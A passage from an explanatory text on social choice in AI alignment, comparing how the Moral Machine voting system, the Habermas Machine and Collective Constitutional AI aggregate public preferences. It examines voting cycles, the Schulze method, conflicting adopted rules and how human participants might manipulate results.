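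| Hundreds of annotators or more, in camps with rotated rankings | Approaches 100% as the group grows | Depends on the narrowest margin | A menu or proportional shares, or Borda if one response must serve everyone |
| Annotators with a personal stake in the model | As in the matching row above | High, because they have a reason to misreport | Random dictatorship, or Median-of-MLEs if the model can adjust each feature independently |

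## Public votes on how AI systems should behave

Some projects ask members of the public, rather than hired annotators, what an AI system should do or say. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017) uses answers from visitors to the Moral Machine website to decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tests Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements for small groups to endorse. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, turns public votes into principles for training a language model.

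| | Moral Machine system | Habermas Machine | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,303,778 | 5,734, typically in groups of five | 1,002 |
| Alternatives | Any set of crash outcomes | 16 statements in each simulated vote | 275 statements, each adopted or not |
| Ballot | About 14 choices between two outcomes | A ranking predicted from a written opinion | Agree, disagree or pass |
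| Aggregation rule | Average of the voters' fitted weights | Schulze method | Agreement multiplied across opinion groups, with a cut-off |
| Cycles | Impossible after averaging | Possible, but the method resolves them | None between statements, but the adopted rules can conflict |
| Main route for manipulation | Exaggerated consistency | Insincere opinions and critiques | Votes on statements near the cut-off |

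### Averaging the voters first

Each Moral Machine dilemma offers two outcomes, and a different group dies in each. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of women, doctors or dogs who would die. They fit a set of weights to each voter's answers, and her score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. Their model, called Thurstone–Mosteller, resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve:

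P(x preferred to y) = Φ(score of x − score of y)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. They then average the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In a new dilemma, the car picks the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

The researchers prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after this step. If alternative a scores higher than alternative b, then under the averaged model any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. So a does at least as well as b under any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and never penalises an alternative for moving up a ballot. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin are all such rules, so the highest-scoring alternative wins or ties under each of them. The model's majorities also follow the order of the scores, so they can't cycle.

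This guarantee applies to the averaged model, not to the voters. Suppose three equal camps give a, b and c the scores (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). According to the camps' own models, majorities of 57% prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The averaged scores are all 1, so the averaged model has a three-way tie instead of a cycle. Averaging can also reverse a majority. If two thirds of voters score a one point above b and the rest score b three points above a, 56% prefer a, but b has the higher average.

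Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much averaging changes the result by comparing the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Borda and majority rule pick the same winner when there are two outcomes, so averaging reversed the majority in at most about 2% of the two-outcome dilemmas. The loss seems small for this population, but the test relies on each voter's fitted model being correct. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter yielded the right winner 84.3% of the time, while Moral Machine voters gave about 14 each.

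As in the RLHF methods that estimate separate rewards, a voter can gain influence by answering more consistently than her real preferences warrant. With 14 answers and 23 features, some set of weights will often explain every answer, and doubling those weights improves the fit further. Her influence then depends on how the developer limits the size of the weights. One voter exaggerating among 1.3 million would rarely matter, but an organised group could change the result in dilemmas where two outcomes have nearly equal scores.

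### The Schulze method

The Habermas Machine keeps participants' preferences separate until a vote combines them. Participants write short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these predicted rankings. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements, which the participants themselves then rank in a vote under the same rule. They then critique the winner, and the machine drafts revised statements for another vote.

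Because each person keeps a separate ranking, the majorities can cycle. The Schulze method resolves cycles by comparing chains of majority wins. The strength of a chain is the number of voters behind its weakest win. Alternative x finishes above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. The table shows the strength of each chain for the eleven annotators described earlier.

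| Pair | Strongest chain in one direction | Strongest chain back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a beats b: 7 | b beats c, c beats a: 6 | a above b |
| b and c | b beats c: 9 | c beats a, a beats b: 6 | b above c |
| a and c | a beats b, b beats c: 7 | c beats a: 6 | a above c |

Response a wins, and the method overrides the narrowest majority, the 6–5 vote for c over a. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins, because no chain leads to it from any other alternative.

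The final order can't contain a cycle. Let p(x, y) be the strength of the strongest chain from x to y. Joining a chain from x to y with one from y to z gives a chain from x to z, so p(x, z) is at least the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z). Suppose x finishes above y and y above z, but p(z, x) is at least p(x, z). If p(x, y) is the smaller of the two, the chain from y through z to x is at least as strong as p(x, y), so x can't finish above y. If p(y, z) is the smaller, the chain from z through x to y is at least as strong as p(y, z), so y can't finish above z.

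Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that isn't affected by near-copies, since one language model may write many similar statements. Suppose three of five people favour a compromise and two favour a firm refusal. If the slate has three versions of the compromise and each supporter ranks a different one first, the refusal wins under plurality by two votes to one. Under the Schulze method, every version of the compromise beats the refusal by 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

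If five people ranked 16 statements at random, the chance of no Condorcet winner would be between about 43%, the figure for three voters, and 63%, the limit for large groups. The real rate is probably much lower, because the statements draw on the participants' own opinions and some are better written than others. Tessler and colleagues published their human feedback data, so researchers could count the actual cycles.

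The √n estimates of coalition size aren't useful for groups this small, where each participant is a fifth of the electorate. The Schulze method doesn't prevent manipulation. In the eleven-annotator example, the four annotators who rank b c a can put c first, which makes c beat both rivals by 6 to 5 and gets them their second choice instead of their last. In the Habermas Machine's simulated vote, a participant would have to manipulate the result indirectly, by writing an opinion she doesn't hold.

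The critique stage helps to protect minorities, but it might also reward people who overstate their objections. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements but 0.36 in the revised ones. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input, and they call for research on strategic behaviour. They also say that using rankings rather than strengths of preference may make exaggeration less effective.

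Participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. According to the 2026 paper, tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to this kind of endorsement. This result supports predicting and counting each person's preferences but doesn't show that the Schulze method works better than other voting rules.

The same paper proposes a way to include 1,000 people. They would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. This would let people inspect the statements at each level. But if each table and each cluster counted as one vote at the next level, a position could win with only 216 supporters, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Such an extreme result may be unlikely because the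 machine looks for compromises, but designers should compare the final statement with a direct vote of all participants.

### Separate votes on separate rules

Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements and can add their own. A sample of American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. Moderation reduced these to 275. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into the written principles that a language model uses to compare responses in Constitutional AI.

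Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two. Each statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that does. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in both groups.

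Each vote has only two possible results, adopting the statement or leaving it out, and a majority between two alternatives can't cycle. Nor can the scores. But a set of popular rules may be impossible to follow together. Consider three possible rules for a medical chatbot:

- It must answer every question about doses.
- It must know the user's age before it gives a dose.
- It must never ask for or use personal information.

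Any two of these rules are compatible. If three voters each support a different pair, every rule passes by two votes to one, although no voter supports all three. If the voters instead choose among the three pairs, their rankings can form the same cycle as in the three-voter example at the start. Voting on each rule separately avoids the cycle but can pass all three rules, which are inconsistent together.

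A high cut-off makes this less likely. Suppose every adopted rule has 85% support in both groups, and every participant votes on every statement and supports only rules that are compatible with each other. If the adopted rules conflict, every participant must reject at least one of them. Since only 15% reject each rule, a conflict requires at least seven rules. Uneven support between the groups doesn't reduce that number, because the score multiplies the two shares.

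In practice, each participant voted on only some of the statements, and people can agree with two principles without noticing that they can conflict. The researchers' example statements included one about protecting free speech even when content is offensive and another against racist or sexist remarks. A person could reasonably support both, but they conflict when a user asks for a racist joke. Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted each principle independently of the others and left the trade-offs to the model. Cycles can then return during training, because different principles, like different voters, may favour different responses.

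A single vote could matter for a statement near the cut-off. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 per statement if all of them were on the final 275. The smaller group had 386 members and the larger 708 (a total of 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants reported), so about 49 of the votes on a typical statement would come from the smaller group. If one of them switched from agree to disagree, the statement's score would fall by about 0.017. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the cut-off. Since the constitution had room for only 95 ideas, a participant could also gain by voting against a statement she mildly liked to make room for one she preferred.

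*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This criticism is too strong for the two groups that Polis found, because multiplying the groups' shares requires much more than a simple majority, but it is fair for smaller minorities within them. For example, if 5% of all participants form a minority entirely within the larger group, they make up about 8% of that group. If they all oppose a rule and everyone else agrees with it, the rule scores 0.92 and passes easily.

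The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. These results don't show how closely the model followed the principles, and a fair vote on a rule has little value if the model doesn't follow it. The researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed them, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that the question still needed investigation.

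### Whether social choice should guide alignment

Vincent Conitzer and co-authors argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, by An and Du (2026), adds the practical reason that many machine-learning systems already combine people's preferences, often without anyone examining whether the method is fair. For example, an ordinary reward model approximates a Borda count even if its developer never chose a voting rule.

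A serious objection is that the choice of participants and options matters more than the voting rule. Suppose 45% of a population supports a rule, but supporters are 1.5 times as likely to take part as opponents. Supporters will then make up about 55% of participants. No way of counting the votes can reveal this error, and recruiting more people in the same way won't correct it. By comparison, when Boehmer and Schaar's elections had a Condorcet winner, even plurality and Borda usually chose it.

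All three projects made important choices before anyone counted a vote. Moral Machine took votes from anyone who visited its website. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and its moderators removed or merged about three quarters of the submitted statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may feel poorly represented by the statements the Habermas Machine offers them, even if the count is fair. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the statements diverse. If all 16 statements lean towards the majority's view, every voting rule will pick one that does.

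Conitzer and co-authors could reply that their proposal already covers who takes part and what they are asked. The voting rule also affects how much power someone gains by choosing the options. Adding near-copies of an option can change a plurality result, but it can't change which side wins under the Schulze method in the five-person example. But no voting rule can add a missing option, and theorems about voting don't determine who should be eligible to vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey broadly favourable to the approach, also warns that classical social choice alone misses distinctive features of alignment.

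The objection is most persuasive when people largely agree, as they did in Collective Constitutional AI. The median gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a statement was 75 percentage points, so most reasonable rules would rank the very popular statements above the very unpopular ones. When opinion is closely divided or cyclic, the choice of rule can determine the result, as it does for the eleven annotators.

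Developers can test both effects. Recounting the same ballots under several rules takes almost no extra work. Testing the other choices requires a second sample of people, recruited differently, and a second set of options from independent writers. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, recruited voters differently when it worked with some of the Moral Machine researchers on allocating donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and models fitted to their answers predicted about 90% of their choices, according to Noothigattu and colleagues. A group this small can't represent a whole country, but its members knew the problem well and had a direct interest in the result.
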